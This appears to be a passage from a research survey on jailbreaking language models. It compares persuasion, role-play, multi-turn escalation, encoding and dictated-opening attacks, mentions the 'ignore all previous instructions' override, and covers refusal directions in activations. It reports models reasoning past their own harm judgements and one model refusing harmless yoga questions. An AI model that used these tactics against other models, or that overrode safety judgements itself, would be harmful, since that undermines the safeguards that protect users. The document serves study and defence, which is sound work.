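Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, measured how common and how successful different families of jailbreak were in a single exercise. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva, a small model developed at the university, mostly in Italian. The nine tasks ranged from eliciting gender bias to extracting a hidden word, much as in the "marigold" game. The students produced 1,364 conversations with about three adversarial messages each, and 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled all of them by hand but did not report a measure of agreement between labellers.

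| Family | Conversations | Share of all | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation and planted context | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Personas and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Overload and splitting | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Claimed special privileges | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Disguised text | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
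| Ready-made strings found by programs | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a conversation could belong to several families. In the first family, which Giarrusso and colleagues call "data poisoning", the user fills the conversation with gradually worsening requests, invented examples or false facts. The term more often means tampering with a model's training data.

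The most popular families were not the most successful. Students used personas and fiction three and a half times as often as escalation and planted context, which worked slightly better. Attempts using conflicting goals, the second most popular family, were less successful than the average conversation. The students had two hours and presumably began with the techniques they had heard of.

The exact ranking is less certain. The top family of the seven succeeded in 17.2% of 198 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 23%. The bottom family succeeded in 9.4% of 139, which is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 15%. These ranges overlap, and the top three families are practically tied. The tasks also varied in difficulty. Students succeeded in 48% of their attempts to get around an arbitrary restriction, so a family they used often on that task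 would look more effective than it was. The clearest result is that using some technique helped. Conversations with a technique succeeded 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.4% when students simply asked.

Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5 could recognise the attacks in 91 of the successful conversations. It detected a jailbreak attempt in 65.9% of them, and in 78.0% when its instructions included the list of techniques. However, all 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, and even with the list it found only 26% of the families that the human labellers had assigned. Claude Opus 5.5 had an easier task with PIAtlas because it labelled whatever was present in a short text, using a fixed list with detailed rules for borderline cases, whereas GPT-5 had to pick out the techniques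 likely to make the model comply in its next answer.

### Personas and fiction

In one recurring form of manipulation, the user gives the model a character to play, often another AI that has no rules, or places the request inside a story, game or simulation. The model seems to judge the request by the standards of the fiction, although dangerous instructions work just as well outside it.

Most jailbreak prompts on the early forums used personas. Of the 448 prompts that Yu and colleagues collected, 359 (80%) relied on role-play or on simulating another AI. Counting any answer short of a refusal as a success, role-play prompts had an average success rate of 24% across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and simulated AIs had 27%. Despite their popularity, both were only slightly more successful than other single strategies, which had rates of 20% or 21%. Prompts that mixed strategies did best, at 29%.

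It is also unclear how much the persona itself contributes to a jailbreak's success. Yu and colleagues took the most effective prompt in their collection and changed one component at a time. Renaming the characters made little difference. Removing the description of the model's character as unethical cut the success rate by almost half. So did removing the statements that the character never refuses, but these amount to a plain command that needs no fiction.

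Role-play attacks still work on newer models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested 11 known attacks on eight open-weight models. Role-play, ready-made templates and requests wrapped in a formal structure were among the most effective. Unsafe answers rose from 11.1% on plain requests to 18.7% across all attacks. But each category had only one or two attacks, so this is evidence about particular role-play prompts more than about role-play in general. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, possibly because they had learned to recognise what a jailbreak looks like.

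### Claims about the user and pressure on the model

Users can also make claims about themselves, such as that they have a relevant profession, speak for some authority or need the answer for research. The model can't check these claims, but it can't ignore them either, because a question it would otherwise refuse may deserve an answer when a nurse asks it. Criminals have exploited this by posing as security testers.

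Claims of this kind were common in the contest on hidden instructions, where about 51% of attempts argued that the harmful action had a valid justification and 41% impersonated an authority or the user. These attempts succeeded 3.5% and 3.4% of the time, respectively, barely more than the 3.2% for all attempts. In the student exercise, a harmless-sounding context, such as academic research, was the only technique used in at least one successful attempt on each of the nine tasks, so it seems dependable, though not especially powerful.

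By contrast, only 10 of the 448 forum prompts relied on a disguised purpose alone. This is probably because people on forums wanted prompts that would work with any question, whereas an excuse usually has to fit the request.

A related form is emotional and moral pressure, in which the user pleads, flatters, threatens, or says that somebody will come to harm if the model refuses. Models learn from human writing, in which such appeals often work, and developers then train them to be helpful, so a model may treat distress as a reason to comply. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a set of 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including emotional appeals and endorsements by authorities, that researchers have used to rewrite harmful requests.

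The evidence on how well pressure works is mixed. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5. Some of the novices presented the story as a way to protect someone, a pretext that wasn't in the researchers' scheme, and all of them got at least one detailed answer. But fake news was an easy target, since misinformation had the highest success rates of any topic in the study. In the contest against newer models, only 1,152 attempts used emotional manipulation, and 1.6% of them succeeded, the lowest rate of all 27 strategies. Promises of rewards and threats of punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time.

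Broader persuasion is still a problem for the leading models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on those two models and Fable 5.1, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The differences between the three models came from persuasion rather than from programs that adapt their search to the model's answers.

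### Requests spread over a conversation

Some attackers begin with harmless questions and approach the forbidden one in small steps. In an example from *Automating Deception* (2025), the user asks textbook questions about a crime, moves on to its history and penalties, and then claims a profession that would explain an interest in methods. The model appears to judge the newest message against the conversation so far, which by then looks like a legitimate discussion. According to *ContextualJailbreak*, earlier work suggests that safety training can protect better against a harmful question than against harmful material already in the conversation.

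Gradual escalation over several messages has some of the highest success rates. In the student exercise, it succeeded alone in 12 of 36 conversations. *FERRET* (2026), an automated system that can build an attack over several messages, succeeded in 27.4% of 1,000 examples that people checked, but in only 6% of its single-message examples. Recent models are vulnerable too. In one run of *AMT-X* (2026), a multi-message attack at least partially succeeded in 41 of 42 conversations with six models, including GPT-5.2. The run was a "ceiling case" with only seven attempts per model, so it is better evidence that escalation can work than of how often it does.

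Many of the best-known statistics leave out escalation over several messages. The prompts from 2023 were mostly single messages, and Maple and colleagues tested only single messages. Any ranking based on such data will underrate escalation.

Splitting exploits the same weakness by breaking a forbidden task into parts that look innocent, or by turning it into a puzzle whose pieces the model must put together. The model judges each part separately instead of judging the whole task. In the student exercise, the family that includes splitting succeeded 13.1% of the time, but it also covers distracting instructions and extremely long prompts, so the figure is weak evidence of how well splitting itself works. Researchers who label one conversation at a time will miss tasks that a user splits across several conversations.

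### Disguised text and dictated openings

Users disguise a request by misspelling it, encoding it, translating it into a rare language or hiding it in computer code. This works if the model can still read the text but doesn't connect it with the plainly worded requests it has learned to refuse. Disguised requests may have done so badly against Minerva partly because a small model might fail to decode them.

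Disguises did not do especially well against stronger models either. In the contest on hidden instructions, encoded or hidden text succeeded 3.4% of the time and other languages 1.9%. Yet obfuscation appeared in 69% of the LLMail-Inject templates, compared with 5% of those from benchmarks. The LLMail-Inject attackers probably used it more because they also had to get past classifiers and other filters, where a disguise may help even if it does little to persuade the model. PIAtlas defines obfuscation broadly, including rewording and burying a request in noise, but this is a less likely explanation for the gap because the same definition applies to both groups.

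In a dictated opening, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a particular agreeable phrase, or supplies the start of a text for it to continue. This exploits how a model writes, one piece at a time, with each piece fitted to what comes before. Refusals usually come at the start of an answer, so a model that has already begun to agree tends to carry on.

Dictated openings were one of the most effective tactics in the student exercise, with 19 successes and a success rate of 31.1%. The table doesn't show this because Giarrusso and colleagues count them among the conflicting goals, a family with an overall success rate of 11.9%. That family also includes the very common command to ignore all previous instructions. A family's overall success rate can therefore be quite misleading about the individual tactics in it.

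### What has lasted, what has faded and what agents have added

Fiction, claimed purposes and escalation all worked on the models of 2023 and still appear in successful attacks on models from 2025 and 2026. However, nobody seems to have labelled attempts from the same kind of source with the same scheme year after year, so any history of these forms of manipulation has to compare different attackers and targets.

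Ready-made persona prompts have become less effective, at least against the leading companies' models. The "Do Anything Now" family and its rivals lost most of their effectiveness against GPT-3.5 in November 2023. But such prompts still succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations with Minerva, so an old attack can still work against small models whose developers have done less to stop it. Personas have also become less common in attacks on agents. In the late 2025 contest, about 5% of attempts tried to replace the agent's identity and 3% used a simulation, game or fiction. The simulations did slightly better than average, and one of them became the contest's most widely successful template.

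Agents give attackers more kinds of text to forge. An agent reads its user's messages, the output of other programs, and markers that identify the source of each piece of text. In the same contest, 30% of attempts included a fake system message, 21% included invented messages from the user or the agent, and 14% faked the output of a tool. These forgeries work when the model misjudges who is speaking. Fake reasoning, written to look like the agent's own thoughts, appeared in only 5% of attempts but had the highest success rate of any strategy, at 4.3%. The organisers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, so this strategy may work differently when reasoning is on.

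Damianakis and Psounis argue that much of this is less new than it looks, because familiar constructions are arriving through new channels. They examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks on real products and found that none combined more than three of their six classes. In many cases the text was a plain instruction, and the clever part was getting it in front of the agent unnoticed.

### Where the schemes disagree

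Researchers often put the same tactic in different places:

| What the user does | Yu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model act as an AI without rules | Virtual AI simulation | Personas and fiction | Scenario framing |
| Claims a research purpose | Disguised intent | Personas and fiction | Social engineering |
| Dictates the opening of the answer | Structured response | Conflicting goals | Output coercion |

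The second row affects the best-known number in *Guarding the Guardrails*, the 51.0% of conversations that used "personas and fiction". That figure includes conversations in which students merely claimed a harmless purpose. The other two schemes group such claims separately, so the share would be smaller under either.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify prompts that combine techniques. Yu and colleagues put mixed prompts in a separate category, Giarrusso and colleagues gave each conversation as many labels as it needed, and Maple and colleagues assigned each attack to its dominant mechanism. Some schemes hardly overlap. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) has five categories, which include role-play but also "question answering" and "basic compliance". Similar names for two families do not justify comparing their success rates across schemes.

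Damianakis and Psounis compared their six classes of jailbreak construction with the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes. They matched 779 categories to at least one class and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. No category required a seventh class. This result is encouraging, but the same two people designed the classes and did the matching, and they could set aside any category they didn't think described construction. They call the six classes an approximation and have published the conditions under which they would add another.

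Broad classes like these may well hold up for years. A list of specific tactics is less likely to be complete, because researchers build such lists from attacks that people have already made and shared, and many of those people copied each other. In the fake news experiment, most of the self-described experts imitated existing prompts, while the novices, who had fewer examples in mind, wrote more varied ones. The few dozen novices found the protective pretext, which was missing from a scheme that three researchers had built from 448 prompts.

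## Experiments on why safety training gives way

A chat log can show that a jailbreak worked, but not which part of the prompt made it work. To find out why the model reveals the password "marigold" in the gatekeeper stories, for example, a researcher could request a business memo in which the gatekeeper gives a colleague the password. If the memos contain the password just as often, the bedtime story format probably wasn't the cause. Removing or replacing one part of a prompt while keeping the rest is called an ablation.

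### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work. They argued that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A user can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other two goals. For example, the user can tell the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, and this one looks harmless, so the model writes the phrase. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation. In refusal suppression, the user sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

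Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training. For instance, large models learn to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but their safety training probably contains few or no harmful requests in that form. A model may therefore understand and answer an encoded request that it would refuse in English.

If jailbreaks succeed because of competing objectives, dictating the start of the model's reply should work only when those words commit it to agreeing, and style rules should work only when they exclude refusals. If they succeed because of mismatched generalization, disguising a request should work only on models that can read the disguised text, so a stronger model could be vulnerable to a disguise that fails on a weaker one.

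### Thirty methods on three models

Wei and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, all from spring 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, which had already informed the companies' safety training. They tried each request with 30 methods, including sending it unchanged and several ablations. They labelled every answer by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality.

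| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the answer in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
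| Largest combination of tactics | 94% | 81% |

The rules of style provide the best evidence for competing objectives. With GPT-4, they worked on 8 of the 32 requests, while the reversed rules worked on none. Dictated openings provide weaker evidence. The agreeable phrase worked on 7 requests and the neutral greeting on 2, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither opening worked on Claude.

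The Base64 results fit the other prediction. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, and 91% of its answers were neither a refusal nor an on-topic reply. GPT-4 understood the requests and answered a third of them. Encoding only the request did little, but the attack became effective when the answer was encoded too. Wei and colleagues infer that the partly written answer influences whether a model refuses, an effect that a dictated opening also exploits. Their main example of mismatched generalization therefore seems to depend on more than an unfamiliar input.

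Combining tactics worked best. The largest combination also succeeded on 93% of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so the researchers had not simply fitted it to the original 32. For all three models, each of those 32 requests succeeded with at least one of 28 attacks. Counting any success among 28 attempts favors the attacker, but a user who can keep trying has a similar advantage.

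Claude's results also show the limits of training against one kind of attack. Claude resisted every role-play prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it even refused a harmless request framed as role-play. It was still vulnerable to other tactics.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Later researchers have mostly kept their terms. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks into the same two types. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) more cautiously calls the account a prominent hypothesis and says it is not well understood why safeguards fail. It tries to refine the account by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers.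 *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) moves further from the account, arguing that jailbreaks interfere with several stages of a model's decision.

### Persuasion with and without the persuasive part

The idea of competing objectives doesn't predict which appeals will make a model favour helping over refusing. Psychologists have long studied which appeals make people agree to requests. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic.

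For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. In the persuasive prompt for authority, for example, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. The researchers ran each prompt 1,000 times with each of two requests, for a total of 28,000 conversations across the seven principles. Another model judged the answers.

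Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The rise was similar for the insult (28.1% to 67.4%) and the drug (38.5% to 76.5%). When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, for 70,000 conversations in all, the average rise fell to 28 percentage points. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance only about half the time. The rest of the time, compliance was already too high or too low for persuasion to make a difference.

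The team repeated the experiment on models that reason before answering. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

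The table shows compliance with the control prompt and then with the persuasive one:

| Principle | What the user does | Insult, 2025 | Drug, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Gets a milder request granted first | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Unity | Claims a close bond | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |
| Social proof | Presents the request as common | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
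| Authority | Invokes an expert | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Scarcity | Implies that time is short | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Liking | Praises the model | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | Does the model a favour | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |

Newer models may be harder to sway, as Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* infers from the smaller effect, but the requests changed along with the models. For the later study, the researchers also chose substances on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the 16-point rise may not apply to requests that a model always refuses.

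In 2025, compliance with the seven control prompts also ranged from 1% to almost 100%, even though they all asked about the same drug without using the persuasion principle under test. Incidental wording evidently mattered at least as much as persuasion. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against using their figures to rank the principles.

### Social response or imitation

Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that they act like people in some ways without necessarily thinking or feeling like them. The researchers suggest that this happens because models learn from text in which people defer to experts and return favours, and because human raters then reward polite, cooperative answers. On this view, the models imitate human responses to persuasion. Such imitation is hard to distinguish from a more general social response, because both would make a model comply more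 often after a flattering or authoritative message.

Some of the effects have simpler explanations. In the commitment prompts, the model first answers an easier question of the same kind, so the conversation already contains an answer for it to imitate. The social proof prompt in the 2026 study included the claim that students commonly look for such methods, which makes the request seem more legitimate as well as more popular. The scarcity prompt was a machine-readable message implying that a system was about to restart, which barely resembles an appeal one person would make to another.

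*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a technique that the Wharton team had left out. People who refuse a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one afterward. In the original field experiment, making the large request first raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. For the small requests, Jordan wrote 60 questions that each asked for a negative opinion about some class of real institutions. The large requests demanded a full ranking, presented as objective truth, with insults for anyone who disagreed. Nine models received the small request either directly or after refusing the large one.

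The technique made some models more compliant and others less. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the small requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger version, and three other Claude models also became more compliant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 each fell by about 16 percentage points, while those for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. The technique did not significantly increase compliance in any of the three models that responded to persuasion in the 2026 Wharton study.

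The split among the models suggests that each company's later training matters a lot. Models learn from similar text, so if they simply absorbed human reactions from it, a technique that works on people would probably push most of them in the same direction. But one human pattern did carry over to all nine models. Starting with a request that the model refused worked better when that request was a larger version of the next one than when it was unrelated.

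Jordan also tried opening with a harmless question on the same topic, which lowered compliance on every model, by an average of about 18 points. So a pleasant start to a conversation isn't enough to explain the commitment effect, in which the opening request closely resembles the one that follows.

These 60 questions are very different from requests for dangerous help. When Jordan tried the technique on requests from public test sets that models had refused, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan rewrote 265 of them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 on all four attempts. This suggests that the refusals depended more on what the answer would provide than on the topic. It wasn't a jailbreak, because the rewriting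 removed what the original user wanted.

The evidence so far favours imitation over a general human-like social response, although later training clearly changes what a model imitates. A more direct test would be to remove scenes of successful persuasion from the training text and see whether the effect disappears.

### Training models to reason about safety rules

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives developers another way to teach refusals. Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains the model to recall written safety rules and reason about how they apply before it answers. A training example might contain a request, reasoning that refers to the relevant rule, and a suitable answer.

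In principle, this could help with both failures that Wei and colleagues described. A rule against helping with burglary covers a burglary request in any language or code the model can read. Rules can also state which goal takes priority when helpfulness and safety conflict. But the reasoning has to reach the right conclusion, and two studies from October 2025 found that it often doesn't when developers haven't trained it for safety.

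Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave open-weight reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. They divided each chain of thought into stages for identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. Some harmful answers followed reasoning that never identified the risk. Much more often, the reasoning identified the harm but the model then overrode that judgement, which the researchers call self-jailbreak. This happened in nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analysed, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

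They sorted the self-jailbreaks into three patterns, with similar shares in all five models:

| Pattern | What happens in the reasoning | Share of self-jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The model treats a disclaimer as enough protection | 57–59% |
| Benign reframing | The model supposes an innocent purpose, such as education | 37–41% |
| Logical fallacies | The model gets tangled in the prompt's logic | 2–5% |

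Language models did most of the labelling. Two human experts labelled a sample, and their judgements of self-jailbreak agreed fairly closely with the automated ones (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85). A bigger difficulty is that jailbreak prompts often come with an innocent excuse, so when a model reasons that the user may be a student, it may just be accepting what the prompt suggested.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, avoided this problem by using 313 undisguised harmful requests. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning versions of the same models, which had received further training on mathematics, science or code. The chat models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions 60% to 95%. Yet when asked to classify the same requests, the reasoning versions correctly labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

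The models also produced their own excuses, for example that someone asking how to steal credit card details might be testing a shop's security. Yong and Bach searched the training data of one model, s1.1, for phrases typical of such excuses and found none. s1.1 was trained to reason on only 1,000 examples, so even a little innocuous training can weaken refusals.

Across the models, Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, much less than Mao and colleagues did. Mao and colleagues also counted warnings, which may explain part of the difference. Without warnings, benign reframing and logical fallacies account for 0.937 × 0.43 = 40% of DeepSeek-R1's harmful answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range. This comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ too, but it suggests that elaborate self-persuasion is less common than the 93.7% figure implies,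 and that a model often notes the danger, adds a disclaimer and answers anyway.

### What training the reasoning achieves and costs

Yong and Bach easily restored refusals in s1.1 by adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to its 1,000 training examples and retraining it. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was just as good at mathematics and science. However, about 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained some self-jailbreaking, so the model had become more likely to refuse despite its own excuses.

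Other researchers have found that safety training causes a larger loss of ability. On Qwen3-32B, Mao and colleagues found that an existing method called SafeKey reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 35.2% to 7.3%, but also lowered the model's score on a hard science test from 65.7% to 54.3%. Their own method, which corrects only the steps where the reasoning goes wrong, reduced the attack success rate to 3.2% and left the science score at 62.4%. The loss of ability seems to depend on the training method, so it may be avoidable.

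These models are small or now fairly old, and most had received little safety training for their reasoning. The results show what can happen without such training, but are weaker evidence about the leading companies' current models. Reasoning about safety does not guarantee that a model will resist jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found that combined tactics succeeded far more often than a single tactic in a small test of an OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment. In the Wharton study, the newer models' reasoning sometimes noted that the user was flattering them, but persuasion still raised compliance overall.

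### Which attacks the two failures explain

Wei and colleagues' account works best for attacks like the ones they designed it around. It explains why the exact content of a style rule matters and why an encoding has to be readable. Dictating the opening of the response was also one of the most effective tactics in the later exercise with students at Sapienza University.

The success of fictional framing is harder to attribute to a single mechanism. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) attributes it to competing objectives, because the task of writing a good story displaces safety. As evidence, it reports that stories about misinformation worked every time on GPT-4 but only a third of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it describes as less creative and more rigid. This evidence is weak because the two models differ in many other ways. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes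 the success of poetry to mismatched generalization and that of tales mainly to competing objectives, but says both mechanisms probably operate at once.

That may be true, but if researchers can put any successful story under either heading, no result could count against the account. The gatekeeper stories allow a better test. A developer could train the model on a few hundred of them in which the secret is kept, then ask for other kinds of fiction. If the leaks stop and the model still writes good stories, the problem was probably a gap in the training examples. If the model keeps the secret only by refusing harmless stories as well, storytelling and secrecy do conflict, at least for that model.

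False claims about the user don't fit either failure well. When someone pretends to be a nurse, the model can understand the request, follow the intended rule and still help the wrong person. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* classifies harmful requests disguised as educational questions as competing objectives, but in such cases the model may simply lack information about who is asking.

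Self-jailbreaking is the most serious challenge to the original account. Yong and Bach used requests in plain English. The original models refused nearly all of them, and the retrained models could still identify them as harmful. So the input was familiar, and no user had set one goal against another. Training in mathematics may have strengthened the goal of being helpful, or safety training may never have covered long chains of thought, which would make this a mismatch in what the model writes instead of what it reads. The second explanation seems to me to fit the repair better, since it would be surprising if 50 examples were enough to settle a deep conflict between goals.

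### Whether more capable models are safer

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would not solve either problem. For competing objectives, they pointed to the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In simplified form, training tries to maximise:

human preference score − penalty for drifting from the earlier model + reward for predicting ordinary text

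Safety enters the training objective mainly through the preference score, so it competes with the other terms at any model size. This shows that a trade-off exists but not how large it is, and developers can give safety more weight.

For mismatched generalization, they expected more capable models to be more vulnerable, since safety training has to cover each new skill. The 2023 results showed both trends. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, the success rate of the popular role-play prompt fell from 97% to 75%, while Base64's rose from 3% to 34%. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) adds that ciphers and rare languages seem to lower the quality of a model's answers, so these disguises could become more dangerous as models get better at reading and writing them.

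In the late 2025 contest on hidden instructions, encoded or hidden text succeeded about as often as the average attack, and attacks in other languages succeeded less often. The models were far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so these results don't show the gap steadily widening. Developers may have extended safety training to unusual inputs, or the models may have become better at recognising disguised harmful requests. The contest tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, so the comparison is indirect.

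Training the reasoning models in mathematics and code made them more capable but much less safe, and a small amount of safety training reversed most of the damage. Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Separate filters need this parity too, because a safety classifier that can't read Base64 can't block a request written in it.

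None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo in its safety training as well as its size, and the Wharton team changed both the models and the requests between studies. A cleaner experiment would apply the same safety training to models of several sizes and then attack them all in the same way.

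## Measurements inside the model during an attack

Changing one part of a prompt can show which part made a jailbreak work, but not what happened inside the model. Researchers who have the model's weights can study this by recording the numbers it computes while it reads an attack.

### Turning activations into a measurement

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands long, called the token's activation. The activation reflects that token and the text before it. If a model processes harmful requests differently from harmless ones, their activations should differ in some consistent way, although no single number stands for harm.

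To find that difference, researchers subtract one average from another:

direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The result is another list of numbers, which they treat as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can then measure how closely the activation of a new prompt points the same way:

cosine = (activation · direction) ÷ (length of activation × length of direction)

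The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A cosine of 1 means the two arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two requests for the secret password "marigold" give (2, 4) and (4, 2), which average to (3, 3). Two harmless requests give (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which average to (0, −1). The direction is (3, 3) − (0, −1) = (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A new direct question about the password gives (4, 3), which also has length 5, so its cosine with the direction is (4×3 + 3×4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the request for a gatekeeper story gave (4, −3), its cosine would be (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0, and the fictional disguise would have removed the signal.

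*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions for each. Every model had one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions test whether the direction causes refusals or only accompanies them. Researchers still use the measure, for example on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026).

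### More than one refusal direction

Refusal involves more than a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found several directions that affect refusal independently, as well as cone-shaped regions where every direction affects it.

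*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a task it can't perform. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but distinct. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect of making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed mainly in wording, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. A single reading may therefore predict fairly well whether a model is about to refuse but be of little use for identifying the reason.

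### Registering harm without refusing

After the user's text, a chat model reads a few formatting tokens that mark where its answer should begin. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured activations at the end of the user's request and at the last formatting token. When the model had answered a harmful request, the activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it had refused. At the last formatting token, they resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.

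A model may therefore comply with a harmful request even when its activations resemble those on other harmful requests. This resemblance doesn't imply that the model understands or objects to the harm.

Strengthening either the harm signal or the refusal signal makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two signals differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer on harmless requests to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No".

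A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that the experiment wrongly counted answering "No" to a question as a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow, directly producing the words models use to refuse rather than representing a decision to decline. This weakens the claim that the experiment found a refusal mechanism, but the harmfulness and refusal signals still behaved differently.

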